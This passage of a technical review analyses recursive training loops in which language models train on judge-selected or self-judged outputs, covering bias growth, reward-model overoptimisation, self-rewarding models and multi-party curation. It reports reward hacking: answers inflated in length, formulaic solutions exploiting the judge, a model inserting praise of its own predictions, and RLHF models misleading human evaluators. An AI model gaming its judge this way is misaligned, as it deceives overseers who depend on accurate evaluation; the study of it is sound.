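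The experiments compared retraining, which starts from the original base model in every round, with incremental fine-tuning, which starts from the previous generation's model. The table gives the preference bias of Llama 3.1 8B on the news task and includes control runs that used human text with the same shifting mix.

| Generation | Own outputs, incremental | Own outputs, retraining | Human text, incremental | Human text, retraining |
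|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 62.2% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |

Incremental fine-tuning on the model's own outputs raised the bias by 15.5 points, compared with 9.0 for retraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that bias enters an incrementally tuned model through both its weights and its training data. Retraining discards the weights, so only the data carry the bias forward. By the third generation, the incremental model has also trained on four datasets in turn, while the retrained one has trained on just the latest.

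A model that learned perfectly would reproduce its own answers to each prompt, whatever the mix of prompts, so the bias wouldn't grow. The growth must therefore come from imperfect learning, and the unbalanced prompts probably determine its direction.

The shrinking share of left-leaning prompts seems to matter less than Wang and colleagues imply. In runs with Llama 2 7B that used fresh prompts every round, bias reached 74.0% when that share shrank and 74.6% when it stayed at 40%. It reached 70.6% when the share stayed fixed and the same prompts were reused. Fresh prompts could therefore explain the faster growth that they attribute to user feedback. When the left-leaning share started at 20%, the three results were closer together. Bias reached 69.3% with a shrinking share, 67.8% with a fixed share and fresh prompts, and 67.0% with a fixed share and reused prompts. The paper gives no measure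 of variation between repeated runs for these figures.

The source of the training data made a clearer difference. When half the answers came from another language model, bias still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds of incremental tuning. When only a fifth were the model's own, bias rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round and then fell to 67.4%. Keeping all earlier data, including the original human text, slowed the rise in bias on the news task and gave nearly the same result as human data on the creative-writing task.

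On the math problems, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds. Overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the models became better at hard problems.

### Adding selection to the same loop

Wang and colleagues then added a fixed judge as a remedy, which made the process a curated retraining loop. The model generated several answers per prompt, at least four, and the judge kept those with the highest reward:

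$$R = r_1 + 3\,r_2$$

On the news task, $r_1$ is a fluency score between 0 and 1, and $r_2$ is +1 if the answer is similar enough to the article's real continuation and −1 otherwise. Similarity can change the reward by 6 points and fluency by at most 1, so the judge separates similar answers from dissimilar ones and uses fluency only to rank answers within each group. The method also collects extra answers from the disadvantaged group to counteract the shift in prompts.

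This combination reduced bias the most of the five strategies tested on the news task, with both retraining and incremental tuning. On the creative-writing task, it came second to keeping all earlier data. The judge here resembles the verifier with a centre near the truth, because it compares each answer with human text. That is probably why selection helped, but it also limits where the method can work, because new prompts from users don't come with a human answer to compare against.

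In another experiment, the judge scored only text quality, not political content. Wang and colleagues used these scores to build preference pairs and trained on them with DPO for three rounds. Preference bias fell from 63.1% to 61.3% with incremental tuning and to 62.5% with retraining. In a third run, with a fixed set of prompts, it rose to 67.6% and then fell to 64.6%.

The covariance law predicts little change if right-leaning and left-leaning continuations get similar quality scores, so these results fit the theory. They don't prove that selection stopped the growth, because DPO also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways. Text quality rose in all three runs, but Wang and colleagues measured it with the same score they had used to build the pairs, so a flaw in that score would have gone unnoticed.

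### Several rounds against a fixed reward model

Length is the clearest case of a judge's preference growing over several rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with three rounds of DPO. The first round used existing answers. In each later round, the current model wrote two answers per prompt, the same reward model chose between them, and training continued from the latest model. DPO penalizes movement away from a reference model, but the reference was also the latest model, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to where it started.

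GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Preview, a version of GPT-4. A length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Three rounds with length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

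Without a length penalty, answers became about four times as long as at the start and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning in these longer answers. The raw win rate did not reveal these problems, since it was higher than in the run with the penalty.

With a length penalty from the second round on, the length stayed near 2,000 and the length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. Apparent quality thus rose throughout three rounds with a fixed judge. Unlike in the other run, the developers knew which feature the judge overrated and could measure it exactly.

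The same run looks less successful on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 72.0% before training and 73.7% after the first round, but fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Meanwhile, the average reward of the model's answers rose from −5.28 in the second round to −4.31 in the third. Truthfulness on another benchmark improved from 52.5% to 57.6%, and most other scores changed little. Training on the judge's preferences evidently improved some skills and weakened others, which a single win rate can't show.

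Li and colleagues' work makes it easier to see a weakness in the win rates. GPT-4 produced the rankings used to train the reward model and also evaluated the final model. Any preference that GPT-4 and the reward model share would raise the measured win rate without making the answers better for people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only GPT-4 as a substitute for human judgement.

Retraining the reward model between rounds can change this pattern. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) did this over five rounds. Bias approached its maximum early and grew much more slowly by the fifth round, but so did the win rate.

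### Several rounds without retraining

Two other studies repeated generation and judging without retraining the model, so they test the judge's choices over many rounds but not how errors accumulate in a model's weights.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) had a language model revise answers repeatedly, either unchecked or with a judge that checked each revision and stopped the process when quality fell. The two versions were about equal after one or two revisions, but after more, the judged version won up to 72.5% of comparisons. Unchecked revision had made some answers worse, so even an imperfect judge could help by stopping it. GPT-4 decided the comparisons, so the result may reflect a preference it shares with the judge.

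*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring against exact answers. A model converted images of 748 tables from two datasets into structured text, a judge pointed out errors, and the model tried again for eight rounds. Better versions appeared, but the judge failed to pick them out. The paper argues that a judge can agree well with people across many different outputs and still be unable to rank slightly different versions of the same output. The judge in a curated loop faces a similar task in late rounds, when few large differences between outputs remain.

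## When the judge is retrained along with the model

A fixed judge repeats the same errors in every round. If developers retrain the judge between rounds, different outputs may score highest, and the training loop may end at a different point. Whether that point is closer to what humans value depends on how much new information people provide in each round, and which outputs it covers. At one extreme, people compare the newest model's answers in every round and the judge learns from their choices. At the other, the model judges its own answers and people contribute nothing after the start.

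### Fresh labels on the newest outputs

Selection makes overrated outputs more common, and so easier for human raters to find. Suppose that, in the version of the four-kinds example where only one answer in 10,000 is judge-pleasing but wrong, the judge scores these answers 2.5 and chooses among very many candidates. Raters who look at 4,000 answers from the first model have a 33% chance of seeing at least one of them. If they instead look at 1,000 answers from each of generations 0 to 3, the chance is over 99%, because the share of these answers has grown to 0.34% by generation 3. At that point average human value is 1.75 and still rising, so a judge retrained on the raters' labels could mark the wrong answers down before they do noticeable harm.

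Selection also removes most of the outputs that a judge underrates. Suppose that, with the usual starting shares, a judge scores excellent answers 0.5 and the other three kinds correctly. Ordinary answers then score highest, and after ten rounds only about one answer in 900 is excellent. Raters who start labelling then will rarely see an excellent answer, and the loop stays at a human value of 1 unless the judge learns that excellent answers are better. Labels on the newest outputs therefore correct overrating more reliably than underrating, which is a reason to start labelling early and keep the old labels.

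### Iterated RLHF with a simulated rater

In each round of iterated RLHF, researchers collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the judge on them and then optimise the model against the new judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters.

The researchers trained a model with 410 million parameters, using judges with 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each round, the latest model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. After training a judge on these choices, the researchers ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds, and one with four.

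The gap between judge and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances for every way of combining the labels, if training restarted from the base model. This was true even when the judge was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first judge had, so the improvement must come partly from which outputs the labels cover.

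Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, pooling gave the judge four times as many comparisons as using only the newest labels. When Wolf and colleagues instead sampled a constant number of labels from all rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from the number of labels.

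The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for a judge trained on $M$ comparisons suggests one reason. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 0.17 standard deviations of human value, but going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by only 0.07. Their theory doesn't model rounds, so it matches these results only qualitatively.

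### Restarting and settling down

The starting point of each training round also made a large difference. Restarting from the base model was the most robust. When training continued from the latest model, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from weights between the old starting point and the latest model improved results steadily on average, but strongly overoptimised runs still did not recover.

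The idealised loop would have recovered easily. One round with a perfect judge and unlimited candidates would raise the average human value of generation 6 in the original four-kinds example from 0.00 to 1.72. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in their experiment to falling entropy, which left the model's answers too uniform for further optimisation to work. A restart avoids this loss of variety and also stops the errors of successive judges from adding up in the model.

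Repeatedly retraining the judge is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues describe a judge as performatively stable if it stays the same when a developer trains a model against it and then retrains the judge on that model's outputs. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a judge if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning can break that condition, and so can the curated loop, where a tiny change in scores can produce a completely different final model. Stability is also a weak guarantee, because a stable judge only has to be right about outputs that its own model still produces. For example, a judge that underrates excellent answers can be stable once its model stops producing them.

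As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model provided both the labels and the final scores, so the simulation can't show what happens when raters are wrong. If real raters also liked the judge-pleasing answers, fresh labels would confirm the judge's mistake in every round. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites some evidence for this risk from earlier work, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators.

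### What a self-judging loop repeats

In a self-judging loop, one model both writes the answers and scores them, so training it on its highest-scoring answers also changes the judge. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the model writes more answers of that kind. The next judge has then learned from more of those answers and from the scores that favoured them, and nobody outside the loop corrects those scores.

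If the judge learned its own verdicts exactly, its ranking of outputs would never change. Retraining could only make it more confident, which would bring the loop to the same end point sooner. For example, if each retraining doubled the gaps between the scores of the usual four-kinds judge, three rounds would have the combined effect of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rounds with the fixed judge. Average human value would then be −0.30, compared with 1.05 after three rounds with the fixed judge.

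Real models learn inexactly, so the ranking can get better or worse. Training may spread an error to similar answers or help the model apply knowledge it already has. It adds no new information about what people want, so a self-trained judge can make better use of the human labels and human text it started with but can't learn a preference that they don't reflect.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a pure form of self-judging in which an answer's score is its log probability under the current model. In a curated loop with unlimited candidates, this score gives the update

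$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)^2}{\sum_y p_t(y)^2}$$

Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the answer that was most common at the start takes over. If each kind in the four-kinds example were a single answer, the ordinary answer's share would grow from 60% to 79% and then 95% in two rounds, while the excellent answer's share would fall from 10% to less than 0.1%. Average human value would end at 1, above the first model's 0.79 but one point below the best available. Fu and colleagues study an update with a KL penalty relative to the current model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the exponent is $1 + 1/\beta$ instead of 2, and the same answer still takes over.

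Their main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that share is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. Here $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the first model gives its most likely answer. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top two answers. Since the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

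The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. The definition of $c$ includes the first model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem is also about confidence, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer. With exact learning, the first model determines which answer wins. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference.

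### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own scores for its answers. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. To measure win rates, they had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

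| Training | Average length | Win rate | Pairs ranked as humans would | Perfect scores given to humans' top choice | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 41.5% | 60.3% |
| One self-judged round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 44.3% | 59.3% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 43.2% | 57.7% |

Over two rounds without new human labels, the model's agreement with human judgments rose by 3.0 points. Training on examples based on human rankings had earlier raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. All these figures come from a fixed set of human-written answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the model judged its own much longer answers. The share of perfect scores that went to people's top choice matters more for a training loop, and it rose and then slipped back.

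Answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the higher win rates. Their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. They ran only two self-judged rounds and expect the improvement to level off eventually.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the model a third task, comparing pairs of its own judgements, so that training can favour the better ones. The experiments began with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the same kind of human judging data. To control length, the selection step took the shortest of the answers with scores near the top. Only the first two of the four rounds trained the judge. The table compares the results with self-rewarding under the same length control.

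| Self-judged rounds | Length, self-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate | Length, meta-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 1,983 | 26.9% | 1,949 | 27.9% |
| 2 | 1,940 | 30.4% | 2,001 | 32.7% |
| 3 | 1,967 | 34.9% | 2,064 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 2,005 | 35.5% | 2,003 | 39.4% |

Answer length hardly changed, and training the judge gave a higher win rate in every round. But the judgements developed new faults. When the model compared two of its own judgements, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score it gave to answers written by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, and a judge that gives nearly every answer full marks can hardly select between them.

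Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds. On pairs of answers from the original Llama model, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, up from 56.0% before any of the training. So although the model's answers improved, it ended up only slightly better at judging text it had not written.

### When self-judging improves accuracy, and when it only persuades

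Researchers can check a self-judging loop against the correct answers on mathematics problems. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. More recent results range from large gains to none.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was the log probability that the model itself would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge made little difference.

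When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or insisting that it was the only logical conclusion. The original judge evidently had this weakness from the start, but the model's solutions exploited it only after longer training.

Zhou found no gain in accuracy even at the start. In that experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote GSM8K answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its verdicts with DPO. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy had stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate stayed level.

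At the start, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Retraining on the accepted answers could have raised accuracy from 21% to as much as 28% in one round if the model learned perfectly. The actual gain would depend on how many questions the model always got wrong, because selection can't help with those. Without room to reason, the model probably couldn't learn to answer new questions correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers look correct. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% after, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

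Zhou also derives a limit on the damage. Let $a$ be accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is then $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, which exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

A judge therefore has fewer chances to err in favour of an accurate model. When Zhou allowed reasoning, accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was only 9–13 points. The limit depends on the model's current accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a collapse like the one Rentschler and Roberts observed after accuracy had reached 90%.

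A judge can also improve during self-training. In *J-Zero* (2026), a model that sets tasks, a model that solves them and a judge all train together without outside data. The judge's accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly because it got better at difficult pairs of answers. This counts against the idea that self-trained judges must get worse, but the benchmark doesn't include the newest model's highest-scoring answers.

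### Several judges instead of one

Using several judges is a common way to make scores more reliable without collecting new labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus $\lambda$ times their variance. As in other simulations, a gold reward model provided the labels and the final test. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

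With best-of-$n$ selection up to $n = 12{,}500$, taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, even with the reversed labels. Taking the plain average did not prevent it when labels were noisy. All three methods gave a higher final gold score than a single judge, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single judge needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

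These rules help only when the judges disagree about the overrated outputs. Suppose that in the four-kinds example four judges score the judge-pleasing answers 2.5 and a fifth scores them 1.5, while all five score excellent answers 2. The average for the judge-pleasing answers is 2.3, still above 2, so a loop that uses the average ends with wrong answers. Their lowest score is 1.5, so a loop that uses the lowest score ends with excellent answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-$n$, the penalised score is 2.22, and the loop again ends with wrong answers. If all five judges give 2.5, no rule helps. Judges trained on the same labels are likely to share any mistake in those labels.

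In iterated RLHF, the judges from different rounds are trained on different outputs, and their scores can be combined. When the judges had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores worked no better than using the latest judge alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked better, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling the labels.

Judges from different developers still share many errors. Zhou tested a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model that accepted an answer only if all three did. Before self-training, the panel accepted 44% of the Qwen model's wrong answers. If the three had made mistakes independently, it would have accepted only 24%. After the Qwen model was trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers, and 65% in an average over three seeds. Training directly against the panel's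 verdict didn't solve the problem either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four judges from different model families, and their model's accuracy eventually collapsed as before.

Making the judge solve the problem before it used the model's answer did help. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. In Zhou's experiment, the false acceptance rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method requires questions with a definite answer and a judge that can solve them. The judge correctly solved about 93% of the problems that the answering model got wrong, but this case was unusually favourable because the experiment's design stopped that model from reasoning.

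### How much labelling a loop needs

Training can include some new human information without collecting 1,000 new comparisons per round. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on a small fraction of training prompts and let it grade the rest without one. In long runs that had previously collapsed, accuracy stayed stable when the judge had correct answers for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. The judge could use these answers to check the model's current output, including any new trick. In self-rewarding training, by contrast, all the human labels were for answers that existed before the loop began.

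The form of the reward may also explain why 1% was enough. Because the reward is a logarithm, a solution gets a very large negative score when the judge has the known answer and rates the solution as almost certainly wrong. A trick that gains a little reward on most prompts can therefore lose much more on the few with known answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in training models to predict how a software environment will respond. Its model had learned to insert praise of its own predictions to get higher scores from the judge, so part of the reward now comes from a rule-based check that such praise can't affect.

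Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so people must label the outputs, and a small set of labels can make a judge look better than it is. Labels used to tune a judge can't also be used to test it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time.

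If raters label 1,000 random outputs in each round, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any flaw that affects 0.3% of outputs. When the judge chooses among four candidates, a flaw's share of outputs can at most quadruple each generation, so a flaw below 0.3% in one generation can't exceed 1.2% in the next. This assumes that retraining reproduces the judge's picks exactly, that raters recognise the flaw when they see it, and that a few examples are enough to correct the judge.

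## When several parties do the selecting

A model's outputs often go through two selections before the next model trains on them. The developer's judge picks which outputs to release, and the public then decides which of those to share, upvote or keep. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ask whose preferences survive when both selections happen in every round.

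### An owner and a public

The model's owner selects outputs by a score $r_O$, and the public selects by a score $r_P$. The sets of outputs that score highest under each are $A_O$ and $A_P$. Both parties follow the usual choice rule, and their preferences never change. In each round, the owner picks from the current model's outputs and a new model trains on those picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and its picks join the dataset from which the owner selects next. The original human data shrink to a negligible share.

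Falahati and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the two top sets coincide, the loop ends as it would with one judge. If they overlap, only the outputs in both sets survive. If they are disjoint, the owner has priority by Theorem 4, and only the public's favorites within the owner's top set $A_O$ survive.

Falahati and colleagues suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to keep outputs diverse. Their limits don't support this, because the overlap between two top sets can't be larger than either set, and when the sets are disjoint, the surviving outputs are a subset of $A_O$.

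### Who wins when the top sets are disjoint

The disjoint case depends on how the public's picks reach the next model. Suppose both selections feed it and both parties choose among very many candidates. The owner's selection multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r_O(x)}$ and the public's by $e^{r_P(x)}$, up to rescaling, so after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,(r_O(x)+r_P(x))}$$

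The limit is the top set of $r_O + r_P$, regardless of which party selects first. This is consistent with the first two cases, since an output that both parties score highest also has the highest sum. An example with three outputs shows that it contradicts Theorem 4.

| Output | Owner's score | Public's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's favourite | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Public's favourite | 0 | 3 | 3 |

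Theorem 4 implies that the loop ends with only the owner's favourite, which is worth nothing to the public, while the sum implies that it ends with only the compromise. If the three outputs start out equally common, the compromise makes up 58% of the output after one round and 99% after five.

Falahati and colleagues set the next model equal to the distribution of the owner's picks, and they assume that the dataset the owner selects from is approximately the current model's output. Taken literally, these choices leave the public out of the recursion. The limit would then be all of $A_O$ in its original proportions, with no refinement by the public and, in the overlapping case, no restriction to shared favourites. So the literal recursion doesn't give Theorem 4 either, although the two agree in the example, where $A_O$ holds a single output.

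The owner does get priority if its selection is much stronger than the public's. An owner that released only outputs in $A_O$ would leave the public nothing else to choose from. In a milder case, the owner's scores are three times as far apart, so the sums become 9, 8 and 3 and the owner's favourite wins. With two parties, rescaling one party's scores can therefore change where the loop ends, whereas with a single judge it changes only the loop's speed.

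This also affects Falahati and colleagues' theorem that neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The theorem is plausible if the owner has absolute priority, but when the two weightings multiply, the owner in the example gains a point by exaggerating its scores threefold.

Their experiments don't settle which account is right. In one experiment, points on a plane stand in for outputs, and each party prefers a circle of radius 1. With the circles' centres 3 apart, the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. The owner's choices used a temperature of 0.5, which in effect doubles the owner's scores. If the public's scores weren't scaled, the weighted sum is also highest at the edge of the owner's circle nearest the public's, so the result fits both accounts.

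In the other experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote short texts whose average length settled at around 4 words, while the public wanted 5–6. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as 1–3 words in the description of the set-up but 3–4 in the caption to the results. If the first is right, 4 words is a compromise outside both parties' ranges. If the second is right, it is the longest text the owner likes, as Theorem 4 predicts.

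In the master's thesis *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, Falahati (2026) concludes that the order in which the parties select is critical. But the order has no long-run effect when there are very many candidates and both selections feed the next model. When each party chooses between only two candidates, the starting distribution can matter. The compromise still wins if the first model gives it and the owner's favourite equally often, but it dies out if the first model gives the owner's favourite 95% of the time and the compromise otherwise, because each selection by the public can at most double the compromise's share.

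### Three properties that conflict

Theorem 5 of Falahati and colleagues says that a loop can't have all of the following properties when $A_O$ and $A_P$ differ.

- **Full coverage** means that outputs only the owner ranks highest keep a share of the total that never shrinks towards zero, and so do outputs only the public ranks highest.
- **Symmetric influence** means that the final model would be the same if the owner and the public exchanged preferences.
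- **Independence from the starting distribution** means that any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same final model.

The conflict is easy to see when the two weightings multiply. Influence is then symmetric, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For full coverage, an owner's favourite and a public favourite must tie for the highest sum, or one of them disappears. But tied outputs keep their original proportions, so the final model depends on the initial one. If Theorem 4 applied instead, the owner's priority would rule out both coverage and symmetry.

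Falahati and colleagues state the result for every recursive loop based on this choice rule, which is too broad. The same four researchers study a different loop in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Each pick follows only one party's score, the first party's with probability $q$ and the second's with probability $1-q$. With very many candidates,

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_O(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_O}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_P(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_P}]}\right]$$

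The growth factors now add instead of multiplying, so an output can survive on one party's support alone. In the three-output example with $q = 1/2$, any first model that can produce all three outputs leads to an even split between the owner's favourite and the public's. At that mix, each favourite has a growth factor of exactly 1, and the compromise has a growth factor of 0.70. The loop therefore covers both parties' favourites, treats the parties equally and doesn't depend on where it started.

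Both parties are worse off with this variety. Each gives the final mix an average score of 1.5, but would have given the compromise 2. The paper describes the limit as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, here measured from the other side's favourite. That is correct only among mixtures of the two favourites, where the largest product is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The compromise, which isn't such a mixture, has a product of 4.

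### How small groups lose their share

When the parties' favourites are far apart in score, the share of each party's favourites in the final model approaches its share of the picks. The paper bounds the difference. If an owner's favourite scores at least $\Delta_P$ below the best output on the public's scale, a public favourite scores at least $\Delta_O$ below the best on the owner's, and near-ties are negligible, then the final share $s$ of the owner's favourites satisfies

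$$\frac{q-e^{-\Delta_O}}{1-e^{-\Delta_O}} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-e^{-\Delta_P}}$$

With $q = 1/2$ and both gaps equal to 3, as in the example, $s$ lies between 47% and 53%.

These bounds assume very many candidates per choice. With $K$ candidates, an output's growth factor can't exceed $K$, even when its supporters are choosing. If a group makes a fraction $q$ of the picks and nobody else would choose its favourite, that favourite can recover from a low share only if $qK$ is above 1. A group that makes a tenth of the picks therefore needs more than ten candidates per choice. When people choose between pairs, any group that makes less than half of the picks eventually loses its favourite.

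The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment shows a loss of this kind. Two judges preferred different classes of image, and the researchers varied how often each one picked. They measured variety by the entropy of the class mix, which is zero for a single class and 2.30 for ten equal classes. Entropy was 1.10 when the judges picked equally often, 0.79 when one judge made 40% of the picks, and 0.04 when that judge made 30%. If the two classes had survived in proportion to the picks, entropy in the 30% case would have been 0.61. Having few candidates per choice (a small $K$) would explain the loss, but the loop kept the same fraction of images as in the experiments of Ferbach and colleagues, which suggests that $K$ was 20. Imperfect learning or sampling is therefore a more likely cause. With equal shares, adding judges increased variety, and five preferences gave an entropy of 1.69.

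### Models that train on one another's outputs

Preferences can also spread between separate models. For example, an image model may generate images from captions, and a text model may then train on new captions for those images. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two such models. In each round, each model trains on a mix of real data, unselected model output and output that users picked. A fixed fraction of the model output comes from the other model. The models may update together or one after the other.

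The system settles at a unique stable point if both models train on a large enough share of real data. A second condition makes the requirement more precise. For each model, let $\varepsilon$ measure how far its training data move when the models' parameters change, $L$ how strongly the slope of its training loss responds to such changes, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Write $a$ for $L\varepsilon/\gamma$ in the first model and $b$ for the same ratio in the second. With both below 1, the condition simplifies to

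$$\kappa = \max\left\{\frac{2a+b}{1-a},\ \frac{a+2b}{1-b}\right\} < 1$$

and the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least the factor $\kappa$ in every round. If the two models are equally sensitive, $a$ and $b$ must be below 1/4. More real data makes the training distributions less sensitive and so lowers $\kappa$. With enough real data, a model's final score also differs from what purely real data would give by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

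Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens at the stable point when one model trains on slightly more curated data. They define alignment $J$ as the average score that a model's users give its outputs on a chosen set of test inputs. If $w$ is the curated share of the first model's training data, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{1-w}\,\langle g,\ S\,u\rangle$$

Here $u$ is the direction in which the curated data alone would push the model's parameters, and $g$ is the direction that raises $J$ fastest. The matrix $S$ accounts for feedback through the other model. Without interaction, extra curation helps whenever $u$ and $g$ point in broadly the same direction. Interaction can make data that would directly improve the model harm it instead.

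For example, suppose users reward only the first of two features of a text model's captions. In each round, the first feature's new value is 1 from the curated captions plus 0.8 times the second feature's previous value, which the image model feeds back. The second feature's new value is −1 from the curated captions plus half its own previous value, also fed back by the image model. If both features start at zero, the rewarded one is 1 after the first round, 0.2 after the second and −0.2 after the third, and it settles at −0.6. A developer who stopped testing after two rounds would conclude that curation had helped.

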